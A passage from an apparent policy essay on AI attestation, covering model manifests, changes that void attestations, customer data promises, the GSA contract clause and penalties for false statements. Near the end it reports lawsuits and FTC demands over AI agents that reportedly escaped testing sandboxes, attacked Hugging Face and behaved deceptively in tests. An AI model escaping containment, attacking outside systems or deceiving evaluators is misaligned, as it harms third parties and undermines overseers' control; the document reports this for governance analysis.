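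Their worked example describes a system that helps recruiters sort job applications. The example lists the system's version, the hash of the model, permitted and prohibited uses, sources of training data, and test results from 50,000 cases. It also states how many days the firm keeps data and gives the hashes of two audit reports. A customer would need more than this to identify a hosted system, because the example has no entry for the system prompt or the version of the safety filter. It also has an issue date but no expiry date.

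Wasi and colleagues expect manifests to spread through government purchasing, as software bills of materials did after the 2021 US executive order. That precedent looks weaker now, because in January 2026 OMB made it optional for agencies to request software bills of materials.

Signing a false entry does not make it true. A developer could choose an easy set of test cases, report an excellent score and sign it. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge this, and distinguish a manifest's integrity (nobody has altered it since it was signed) from its truthfulness. They answer that independent auditors could rerun the tests on the same data, whose hash would be in the manifest. If the score didn't match, the signature would tie the false claim to the firm that made it. Wasi and colleagues also propose revoking certificates when monitoring results differ from the certified ones.

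An auditor who reruns the developer's test can catch an invented score, but rerunning is less effective against an easy test because the auditor would get the same excellent score. The auditor would also need to examine how the developer chose the test cases, or use new ones.

### Changes that should void or renew an attestation

Auditors still have no agreed threshold for which changes are material, but a contract could use terms like these:

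| Change | What should happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | Statements about behaviour lapse until the firm repeats the tests | Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia text changed too |
| Compression of the weights | Statements about behaviour lapse until the firm tests the compressed version | Compression can make a model less accurate, and classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained could not tell compressed models' text from the originals' |
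| New system prompt | The firm repeats the behavioural tests | Altered system prompts caused three incidents with xAI's Grok in 2025, as Chauvin and colleagues note |
| New or altered safety filter | The firm repeats its tests for misuse and for wrongly blocked requests | A filter can change what users receive while the weights stay the same |
| New tool, data source or permission | The statement does not cover the new set-up until the firm tests it | Hidden instructions have another way in, or can do more damage |
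| New serving software, chips or settings | The statement continues if the system passes a short repeat test | Most such changes are harmless, but infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks |
| New host or reseller | The new firm signs its own statement | The same model name can lead to a much worse service, as Zhang and colleagues found with medical questions |
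| Discovery of poisoned data, a compromised library or a stolen signing key | The firm suspends the statement while it investigates | The model may be unchanged, but the evidence for the statement is no longer reliable |
| Publication of a serious new attack | Security statements need a new test | The original tests did not include that attack |
| More failures in use than the statement allows | The firm withdraws the statement and investigates | Either the tests did not resemble real use or something changed unnoticed |

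## How far attestation can govern customers' data held by a few firms

Even if a hospital knows exactly which model it is using, it still has to find out what happens to the patient notes it sends. The firms that receive the notes may store them for a while, let some staff read them or use them to improve a product, and the hospital can see almost none of this.

### What customers hand over, and to whom

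When a doctor asks the assistant to summarise a patient's stay, the supplier and the host receive the prompt and the attached files. If the doctor then removes an allergy the assistant invented, they may also receive the correction, which shows them what an expert thinks a good summary looks like. If the assistant works as an agent, the records also include every search it ran, every file it opened and every action somebody refused to approve. A year of these records could reveal how the hospital schedules its staff and which drugs it runs short of, even if no single prompt contained that information.

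A few firms receive a large share of customers' data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The top three cloud providers served more than 80% of the firms. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

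Ramp, which sells company cards and spending software, tracks which AI firms its business customers pay. The share paying Anthropic rose from 19.5% in January 2026 to 43.8% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* cautions that Ramp's customers are mostly American and that the index doesn't measure how much they use the AI they pay for.

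Many businesses pay more than one developer. Ramp (2026) reported that about 79% of Anthropic's customers in the data also paid OpenAI in January. A second supplier makes a business less dependent on the first, but if the business sends both the same data, a thief has two places to steal it from.

### The argument that customers pay twice

On 12 July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted an essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox". PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* explains that the essay inverts an idea from a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In Arrow's version the seller of information has the problem, because buyers can't judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

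Nadella thinks AI puts the buyer in the weak position. A company pays for a model and must also reveal the knowledge that makes the model useful to it. It has to reveal more to get better results, and it learns very little about what the seller is learning. ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model without giving up* quotes Nadella's essay as saying that this knowledge escapes through "exhaust", which consists of prompts, the tools that agents use and, above all, people's corrections. Nadella expects the profits to go to whoever owns the systems that learn from this exhaust.

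The essay advises companies to keep their own tests of what counts as a good answer, to let models learn only inside an environment the company controls, and to build software that can switch between models. Nothing should leave that environment without the company's consent.

The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* replies that Microsoft sells products for each of these steps. Microsoft also put billions into OpenAI and built Copilot. A customer that followed the advice by moving everything into Microsoft's cloud would reveal less to the model's developer but depend more on Microsoft as host. Microsoft's commercial interest in the advice doesn't make the warning wrong, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that other senior technology executives have given similar warnings.

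A stronger objection is that the leading developers' business terms already forbid the most direct form of the problem. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train on business customers' data by default, and Google Cloud promised not to do so without the customer's permission. But developers could often train on chats from consumer accounts unless the user opted out, so a doctor who pasted notes into a personal account would have lost the protection the hospital had paid for.

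But these promises have exceptions, and one covers what Nadella considers most valuable. Anthropic's policy for business customers allowed the company to train on material that users sent as feedback. A doctor who clicked thumbs-down on a response that invented an allergy might have sent Anthropic the whole conversation, including the doctor's correction.

A developer can also learn from customers without training on their data. For its Economic Index of September 2025, Anthropic used automated tools to sort a sample of business requests by task, which showed what companies were using Claude for. The published results were aggregated and named no customers, but a developer could use the same kind of analysis to decide which product to build next, perhaps in competition with its own customers. A promise not to train on customers' data would not prevent this, so a customer worried about it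 needs a promise that covers every use of its data.

### Five promises and the evidence for them

Developers and hosts commonly promise not to train on customers' data, to keep it only for a limited time, to restrict which staff can read it, to store it in a particular place and to delete it when the contract ends.

An auditor could check a firm's promise not to train on a hospital's prompts by picking some of the prompts, tracing every system that received a copy, and confirming that the people who assemble training data had no access to those systems. The auditor could also search the training data for the prompts. Like any check of a firm's own records, this would miss a copy that nobody logged.

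The hospital can run a test of its own, using a method that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described in 2019. It plants a "canary", a made-up sentence with a random number in it, in the data it sends. When the developer releases a new model, the tester ranks all the possible versions of the sentence by how likely the model finds them. If R is the set of possible versions, the canary's exposure is

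log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

With nine random digits there are a billion versions, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30. If a model wasn't trained on the canary, the chance of an exposure of 10 or more is only about one in a thousand, so a high score is strong evidence of training. A low score is only weak evidence that the canary wasn't used, because models don't memorise all their training data, especially text that appears once. The ranking also requires probabilities that many hosted services don't reveal. Without them, the hospital could only check whether the model completes the sentence.

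Limits on retention are easier to check. In 2025 OpenAI's API kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default to detect misuse, while approved customers could have "zero data retention". An auditor could send marked records through a test account and search the company's storage for them on day 31, but might not think to search backups, debugging logs or outside vendors' systems. Retention limits can also have exceptions. Anthropic's policy in 2025 let it keep content for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged it. A hospital that writes about overdoses and assaults could set off such filters fairly often.

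The evidence for staff access is a list of who has permission and a log of who used it. Some cloud companies also let customers approve or refuse each access request by the company's engineers. The hospital still has to trust that the log is complete and that no administrator can bypass it. It also has to accept some staff access, because a developer will find it harder to catch people who misuse its models if nobody can read flagged conversations.

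A promise about location covers where the data is and who can reach it. Configuration records and a visit to the data centre can support the claim about where the data is. The hospital can also time a server's replies. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a server that replies within a 5-millisecond round trip is at most about 500 kilometres away. This limits how far away that server can be, but a copy of the data could be on another continent.

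Who can obtain customers' data depends on law as well as engineering. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, wherever the company stores it. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's head of legal affairs to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement, and he said he could not. A supplier could truthfully attest that it stores data in France and still have to give that data to US authorities.

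A firm can't fully prove that it has deleted a customer's data, because no search can show that a copy doesn't exist. The best available method is to encrypt each customer's data under its own key from the start and destroy the key when the data is due for deletion. This makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including those in backups that the firm has forgotten. An auditor can check the record of the key's destruction, but the customer has to trust that nobody copied the key or kept the data in readable form. If the firm fine-tuned a model on the customer's data, such as a hospital's letters, it must delete that model as well, since the weights may have retained some of the content.

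### Private inference services

The strongest evidence for some of these promises comes from services that combine remote attestation with hardware designed to keep the operator from looking inside.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple built the servers without the remote-access tools that administrators normally use, and designed them to discard each request after answering it. Outside researchers can download the software, run it on their own machines and claim up to $1 million for finding a serious flaw.

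Hardware attestation is much better evidence than a signed policy. If the software has no means of storing a prompt or showing it to an engineer, the promises about retention and staff access no longer depend on employees' good behaviour. Attestation also supports the promise not to train on customers' data, because readable data never reaches the people who assemble training sets. It does little to support promises about the data's location, since a chip's signature doesn't show which country the chip is in.

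Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs on its own chips, in November 2025. It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. NCC Group found a timing weakness that could have helped to identify users in some conditions. Google considered the risk low.

Apple and Google built their services for features on their own devices, so a hospital would need a commercial service like Cohere's for its assistant. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers for its service, so its users have to trust Apple alone.

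These services also protect data only while the model is working on it. The hospital's supplier may store the finished summary and the conversation in an ordinary database. An agent that looks up a drug on a website sends part of the question to that website. The supplier's attestation should therefore list every place where data leaves the protected hardware.

### The US government's contract

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole US government, has tried to write all five promises into one clause. It published a draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final text at the end of September.

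GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned contractors from using government data to train or improve any AI model. It also banned them from using the data to guide their marketing, strategy or other business decisions, which a promise not to train on the data would still allow. The same bans covered officials' feedback if it contained government data.

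The draft also covered the other four promises. Contractors could keep data only as long as the contract allowed and had to hold it in agreed places, separate from other customers' data. Staff could read it only when strictly necessary, and the government had to be able to see a log of each time they did. When the contract ended, the contractor had to delete the data, along with all copies, backups and custom models, and certify this in writing. The draft did not require anyone else to check this self-attestation.

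Contractors also had to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until they had resolved it, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. By comparison, US health privacy law gives a hospital's suppliers up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach of patients' data.

GSA revised much of its draft data safeguarding clause in June after industry objected to the first version. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two versions. The June text kept the training ban and added bans on selling government data or passing it to unauthorised firms. It replaced the general limit on staff access with technical controls, under which the system would process data without people reviewing the content and log activity without recording the data. Venable's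 *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* confirms that the June text also kept the 72-hour incident notice and daily updates.

The June revision also added an exception under which contractors would not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Few agencies need the weights, but the best evidence that a developer kept government data out of training is a record of what it trained on, which many developers treat as a trade secret. An independent auditor who could read those records in confidence would solve the problem, but an agency that has to rely on the contractor's own documents may never see them.

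GSA issued the final version as a "class deviation", which lets it use the clause before completing formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation, which will involve another round of public comment. Will does not list the training ban among the provisions that GSA changed. Several other terms did change between versions:

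| Term | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Language model products that handle government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Firms below the main contractor | The contractor answers for any firm that provides the AI | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
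| Notice that somebody broke the clause | None, apart from security incidents | Within 72 hours of any known breach of its terms | Within 72 hours of a material violation |
| Liability for the cost of shutting a system down | No limit | A limit for each contract to set | 25% of the affected order |

The second row concerns flow-down, where a supplier must impose a contract's terms on its own suppliers. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final text largely follows that principle. A developer that runs its model for an agency through its own API handles government data, so the terms apply to it. If another company hosts the model and the developer never receives the data, the terms probably don't apply to the developer. This makes sense for a clause about data, but it would be a poor design for claims about how the model behaves,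 because only the developer knows how it trained the model.

GSA's final AI contract clause requires contractors to show compliance through flow-down terms, attestations from subcontractors and records of their own checks, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert by the law firm Wiley. Letson and colleagues had warned that the June version relied heavily on such third-party statements being accurate and complete. The final version requires the contractor's "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors, so if a subcontractor lies convincingly, the agency may find that nobody it has a contract with did anything wrong.

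The final text also protects something close to Nadella's exhaust. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, alone or in combination, how the government works. A log of an agency's searches could therefore count as protected even if every search looked harmless. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that she was pleased with the added clarity but thought a lot of work remained.

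Private customers can copy these terms but may not get a supplier to accept them. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends borrowing the clause's structure for private contracts, particularly its combination of notice of a new model with a chance to test it. Zava also warns buyers not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. US hospitals are in a slightly better position than most businesses. Health privacy law already requires a supplier that handles patients' data to sign a contract limiting how it uses the data, and to bind its subcontractors to those limits. Many hospitals also buy supplies through purchasing groups, which could ask for GSA's terms on behalf of hundreds of members.

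### Events that override an honest promise

A supplier that makes all five promises in good faith and keeps them for years may still have to break one. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in their copyright cases. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, including those of people with no connection to the lawsuits.

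The duty to keep saving new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still held the logs it had already saved. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. If OpenAI had attested in April 2025 that it deleted chats within 30 days, the statement would have been true when signed but false a few weeks later, without any dishonesty by the company.

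The order left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers and API customers with zero data retention. The API customers had the more durable protection, because a court can't order a company to preserve records it never makes. A customer should therefore prefer a system that doesn't store its data over one that promises to delete it later. A supplier that promises deletion should also state that legal orders can override the promise, and should commit to telling the customer about such an order when the law allows.

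Suppliers also change their terms. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and would keep the chats of those who allowed it for up to five years. Business customers were not affected, but nothing except their contracts prevented a similar change for them. GSA's final clause deals with this by overriding any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. A private customer can ask for the same rule, and for the old terms to go on protecting any data it sent while they applied. (The US Federal Trade Commission can act against some deceptive changes, which the next section covers.)

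A supplier may also go bankrupt, and its creditors may want to sell its customers' data. In November 2026 Crowell & Moring reported that an ambiguous privacy policy had led a judge to appoint a privacy ombudsman in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company. In US bankruptcies, this official advises the court on selling consumers' personal information. A business's confidential documents don't get the same protection, so its contract with the supplier should require deletion before any sale.

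### When every customer has the same supplier

Attestation also has little effect on the risks of so many organisations using the same few firms. If 1,000 organisations each keep their data on their own systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of a breach in any year, they will average 10 breaches a year between them. The number will exceed 20 less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose that all 1,000 firms move their data to one provider with better security, whose yearly risk is only 0.5%. The expected number of breaches falls to 5 a year. But in 99.5% of years there are none, and in the remaining 0.5% all 1,000 firms lose their data at once. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such event is about 9.5%.

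Each firm has halved its own risk, but whether the group is better off depends on how the harm grows with the number of breaches. If 1,000 breaches do exactly 1,000 times as much harm as one, the shared provider is better. But a mass breach may do more harm than that, because the same investigators, insurers and courts have to deal with every victim at once. If the harm grew with the square of the number of simultaneous victims, the average yearly harm would be about 110 units with separate systems and 5,000 with the shared provider. To match the separate systems, the provider would have to cut its yearly risk from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 9,100.

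The square is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real curve. A breach might also reach only some of a provider's customers, particularly if the provider keeps their data separate, as GSA's drafts required. But the example understates the risk of using a provider, because it assumes that firms move their data there instead of copying it. A hospital that uses an AI assistant usually keeps its own records and sends a copy, so its total yearly risk rises from 1% to almost 1.5%.

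Attestation could help customers judge whether the provider's risk really is 0.5%, but it can't make the failures independent. It also adds a shared weakness, because all 1,000 customers will probably rely on the same audit report, and if the auditor missed something, they will all be wrong.

Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot that businesses had connected to their customer databases. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Many had good security of their own, but the attackers came in through a connection the organisations had approved.

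Shared suppliers can fail without leaking customers' data. The Cambridge survey described the financial sector's reliance on OpenAI as a notable risk, and The Star lists the survey's concerns as weak resilience, sudden price rises and interruptions to supply. A hospital that depends on automatic summaries may not have enough staff to write them by hand when the service goes down for a day.

Financial regulators have begun to treat dependence on a few providers as a problem for the whole financial system. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes work with industry on concentration among outside model providers. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the sector, which put them under direct European oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no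 specialist AI developer. Such supervisors can ask what would happen if a provider failed, which no single customer can find out.

### Other ways to protect the data

The simplest protection is to send less data. The hospital could give the assistant one discharge letter instead of the whole record, and replace names with codes before anything leaves its own network. This reduces the harm from training, leaks, court orders and bankruptcy, and because the hospital does it itself, it doesn't have to trust anyone else's statement that it was done. But removing names is not enough. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87% of Americans. A useful clinical summary also needs details that may point to one patient, such as a rare disease.

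The hospital could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. No developer would receive its prompts or corrections, and the hospital could check the model's hash itself and decide when to update. But it would take over the host's work of patching the servers and watching for intruders. In the example above, its risk of a breach would return to the 1% that firms had with their own systems, or exceed it if its staff had never run such a service. Society might prefer 1,000 separate risks to one shared one, but each hospital would consider only its own bill and higher chance of a breach.

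Government contractors have an extra difficulty with open-weight models. They don't have to pass GSA's rules on foreign control down to developers of fully open models, who publish the training data and code as well as the weights, but this exception doesn't cover models with only their weights public. Some popular open-weight models are Chinese. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 15% of financial firms used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

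Data portability makes it easier for customers to leave a supplier that breaks its promises or raises its prices. GSA's March draft required contractors to provide tools for exporting all government data, including conversation histories and uploaded files, in open formats that another system could read. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a general right to switch provider and take their data. But exporting data doesn't remove it from the old supplier's systems, so a customer that leaves still depends on the supplier's promise to delete it. The customer will also have to repeat its tests, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

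Competition law can address the use of customers' data more directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from competing with their business users by using non-public data those users generate on the platform. This is quite close to what Nadella fears, and it applies whatever the contract says. However, it covers only services that the European Commission has designated, and a regulator would need the developer's internal records to show that a new product came from customers' data. Rules that brought in more suppliers would also reduce the damage from any one failure. If the 1,000 firms in the example were split equally between two providers with the same 0.5% risk, the expected number of firms exposed each year would still be 5, but a single breach would expose 500 firms instead of 1,000.

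## What a duty to attest should contain and how it could be enforced

A duty to attest could come from legislation, the terms on which governments buy AI, or the membership rules of an industry body. Each route reaches different developers and has different consequences for those that ignore the duty.

### Who would impose the duty

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, studied this choice by looking at how authorities and industry groups had got firms to adopt security standards in fields such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards. It found that a scheme needs an overseer with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and some means of enforcement. Fewer firms complied where one of these was weak. The withdrawn federal software form fits this pattern,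 because it had requirements and a signature but almost no verification.

Mitch and colleagues rated four approaches to the security of advanced AI:

| Approach | Developers it reaches | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation that the government enforces | All that build high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
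| Industry certification | Those that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements. The researchers had too little public data to tell which existing schemes produced the best security, and they interviewed few current employees of AI developers.

Their account of the electricity industry is a warning about relying on self-regulation. After a huge blackout in 1965, US power companies set up voluntary reliability measures. Congress made the standards mandatory only after further blackouts, including the largest, in 2003. AI may be at the voluntary stage. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House on 29 September 2026.

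Federal purchasing terms are a good way to test an attestation's wording, since an agency can revise a contract clause faster than Congress can amend a statute. But a hospital's AI supplier may never sell to a federal agency, so only legislation would give every customer a right to the attestation. Legislation can also lapse. CISA can no longer enforce the chemical industry's security rules because the legal authority for them expired in 2023.

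### Who attests, and to whom

California's SB 53 covers developers based on computing power and revenue, which suits a law about catastrophes. Harm to customers depends more on how many organisations rely on a model and what they let it do. A modest model that processes claims for half a country's insurers could do a lot of damage. A duty to attest should therefore apply to any developer or host with many business customers, and to smaller ones whose systems influence medical care, credit, insurance or similar decisions.

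Every business customer should be able to demand the statement, because most of the cost is in gathering the evidence and sharing the result with another thousand customers adds little. Answering individual questions is expensive, so the law could limit the right to inspect the evidence to customers such as banks and hospitals, and to their auditors.

A standard form would let customers compare suppliers and spare small customers a negotiation they would lose. Its weakness is that industries worry about different failures, such as wrongly refused claims for an insurer or a system inventing a patient's allergies for a hospital. One solution is a form with a fixed core on security and data handling and a separate schedule of behavioural tests for each industry. The supplier would have to answer every core item, though it could answer "no" and explain why, and a blank would count as "no".

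An officer with authority to bind the company should sign the attestation, but a chief executive won't personally know details such as who copied a file of weights last month. One precedent is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which since 2002 has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports. Wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Many companies now have the heads of their divisions certify their own figures first, and an AI developer could do the same with its heads of security, testing and data. The officer should also state that they made reasonable enquiries, because the wording of the federal software form protected executives who made none.

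Each statement should lapse when something material changes, and an officer should reaffirm it every year even if nothing has. The US Defense Department is phasing in a similar rule for contractors that handle sensitive information. For years these contractors largely vouched for themselves, but many will need an outside assessment every three years and a senior official's affirmation every year.

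The signed statement should be public, but the detailed evidence should stay with auditors and regulators. Publication helps enforcement because engineers can report a false claim only if they have seen it.

Integrators should pass on the developer's statement in its original words and add their own about what they built. An integrator that paraphrases a claim about failure rates on English discharge letters may tell a hospital only that the system is "clinically safe". The hospital also needs to be able to sue the developer if the statement is false, but the two usually have no contract. A 1999 statute in England lets two parties give a third an enforceable right under their contract, and US courts generally recognise such rights when the parties intended them. The developer's contract with the integrator should therefore give end customers the right to rely on the statement and to sue if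 it is false.

### What the law can do about a false statement

A customer's most direct remedy for a false statement is under its contract. The customer can leave or claim its losses, but to claim them it has to prove what the statement cost it. If a host kept a hospital's prompts for 90 days instead of 30 and nobody stole them, the hospital would struggle to put a figure on its loss. Software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, so a customer that pays $200,000 a year could lose $5 million in a leak and recover $200,000. The parties can agree in advance on a sum for each kind of breach, as long as it isn't out of all proportion to the likely harm. They can also lift the cap for statements that the supplier knew were false.

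Consumer-protection law also covers statements to the public. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has often treated broken promises about data as deception. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading products, with renting out customers' details after promising not to. The company had also applied a rewritten privacy policy to data it already held. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled charges that it had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. An order like that would help a hospital more than a fine paid to the government. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks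 it.

Vague statements are hard to punish under any of these laws. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, the company whose software breach had led to the federal form, for misleading investors about its security. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, including the claims based on generic assurances in press releases and blog posts. But the judge let the commission pursue its claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described specific practices for passwords and access. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

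For sales to the federal government, the False Claims Act adds triple damages. It also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep roughly 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with security weaknesses while claiming they met security standards. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in.

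### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

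With both sets of documents, the FTC can compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. If a company advertised strict control over its agents a week after an internal report of an escape, the dates alone would be damaging. The FTC could also check promises about data handling. The demands are not accusations, though, and the FTC may close the investigation without bringing a case.

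### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models.

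In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on severe risks.

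In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found.

The case could test whether a general assurance is definite enough to be misleading. There is no set threshold for "robust" monitoring, so OpenAI could argue that the word expresses an opinion. The state will have a stronger case wherever it can compare a specific commitment, such as continuous monitoring, with the logs. The court may also have to decide whether statements about tests of unreleased models can mislead people who use only the released ones. If they can, customers would have a good argument that a security attestation should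 also cover the developer's research systems.

Bonta may also have a firmer promise to rely on. When he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A state can enforce such an agreement without showing that anyone was misled.

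The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit names the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). "Safe" is even vaguer than "robust", so Florida may find it harder to prove that the assurance was false.

### How large a penalty has to be

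A company that signs a false statement faces an expected cost equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If the chance is 10%, a maximum penalty of $1 million, like California's, gives an expected cost of $100,000. For a developer with a turnover of, say, $20 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million and the expected cost $60 million.

| Consequence | Expected cost at 10% detection | Expected cost at 50% detection |
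|---|---|---|
| A $1 million penalty | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $60 million | $300 million |
| $2,500 for each of 100,000 violations | $25 million | $125 million |
| 200 customers leave, each paying $200,000 a year | $4 million | $20 million |

Suppose a false attestation would win a company a contract worth $5 million in profit. A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter the company even if detection were certain. To remove the expected gain, the penalty has to be at least the profit divided by the chance of detection, which is $50 million at 10% and $10 million at 50%. Audits and rewards for whistleblowers can therefore reduce the fine needed by making detection more likely.

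The third row uses the penalty in California's suit against OpenAI, $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Penalties of this size can add up to a large total, depending on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The last row requires only contracts that let customers leave when a statement proves false, not a new law.

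All this assumes that the company weighs the expected costs rationally and that courts impose the maximum penalty, which they often don't. Very large penalties also frighten honest developers. If a careful developer had a 2% chance of signing a false statement, and honest mistakes drew the full $600 million penalty, each signature would carry an expected cost of $1.2 million at a 10% chance of detection. Its lawyers would respond by weakening the statement. The largest penalties should therefore require proof that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and the penalty for an honest mistake that the company corrects promptly should be much smaller.

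### Objections to a duty to attest

Some companies treated the federal software form as mere paperwork, and AI developers might do the same. But some recent failures were of a kind that paperwork covers. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If Thallam is right, a checklist would have helped, as long as somebody checked the answers. California alleges that OpenAI had suitable policies and didn't follow them. Regulators would gain more from inspecting a few answers at random each year than from adding questions to the form.

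Outside audits would burden small developers most. A limited one might cost $300,000, which is 10% of revenue for a developer with $3 million in sales but 0.0015% for one with $20 billion. The payment-card industry deals with this problem by requiring a yearly outside assessment from its largest merchants, while letting most small ones complete a questionnaire and sign an attestation themselves. Mitch and colleagues call this principle proportionality, and it would suit small AI developers whose products don't make high-stakes decisions. These developers should be exempt only from the audit. They should still have to attest truthfully, which is no more expensive for them than for large developers.

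Security staff may worry that disclosure will help attackers. A public list of working attack prompts certainly would, but a statement can leave the prompts out and still give the success rate, the type of attack (hidden text in attachments, for instance) and the features that customers should switch off. An attacker could still learn which of two suppliers is the easier target. That seems an acceptable risk, because attackers can already probe a public product, and customers can't guard against a weakness that nobody has told them about.

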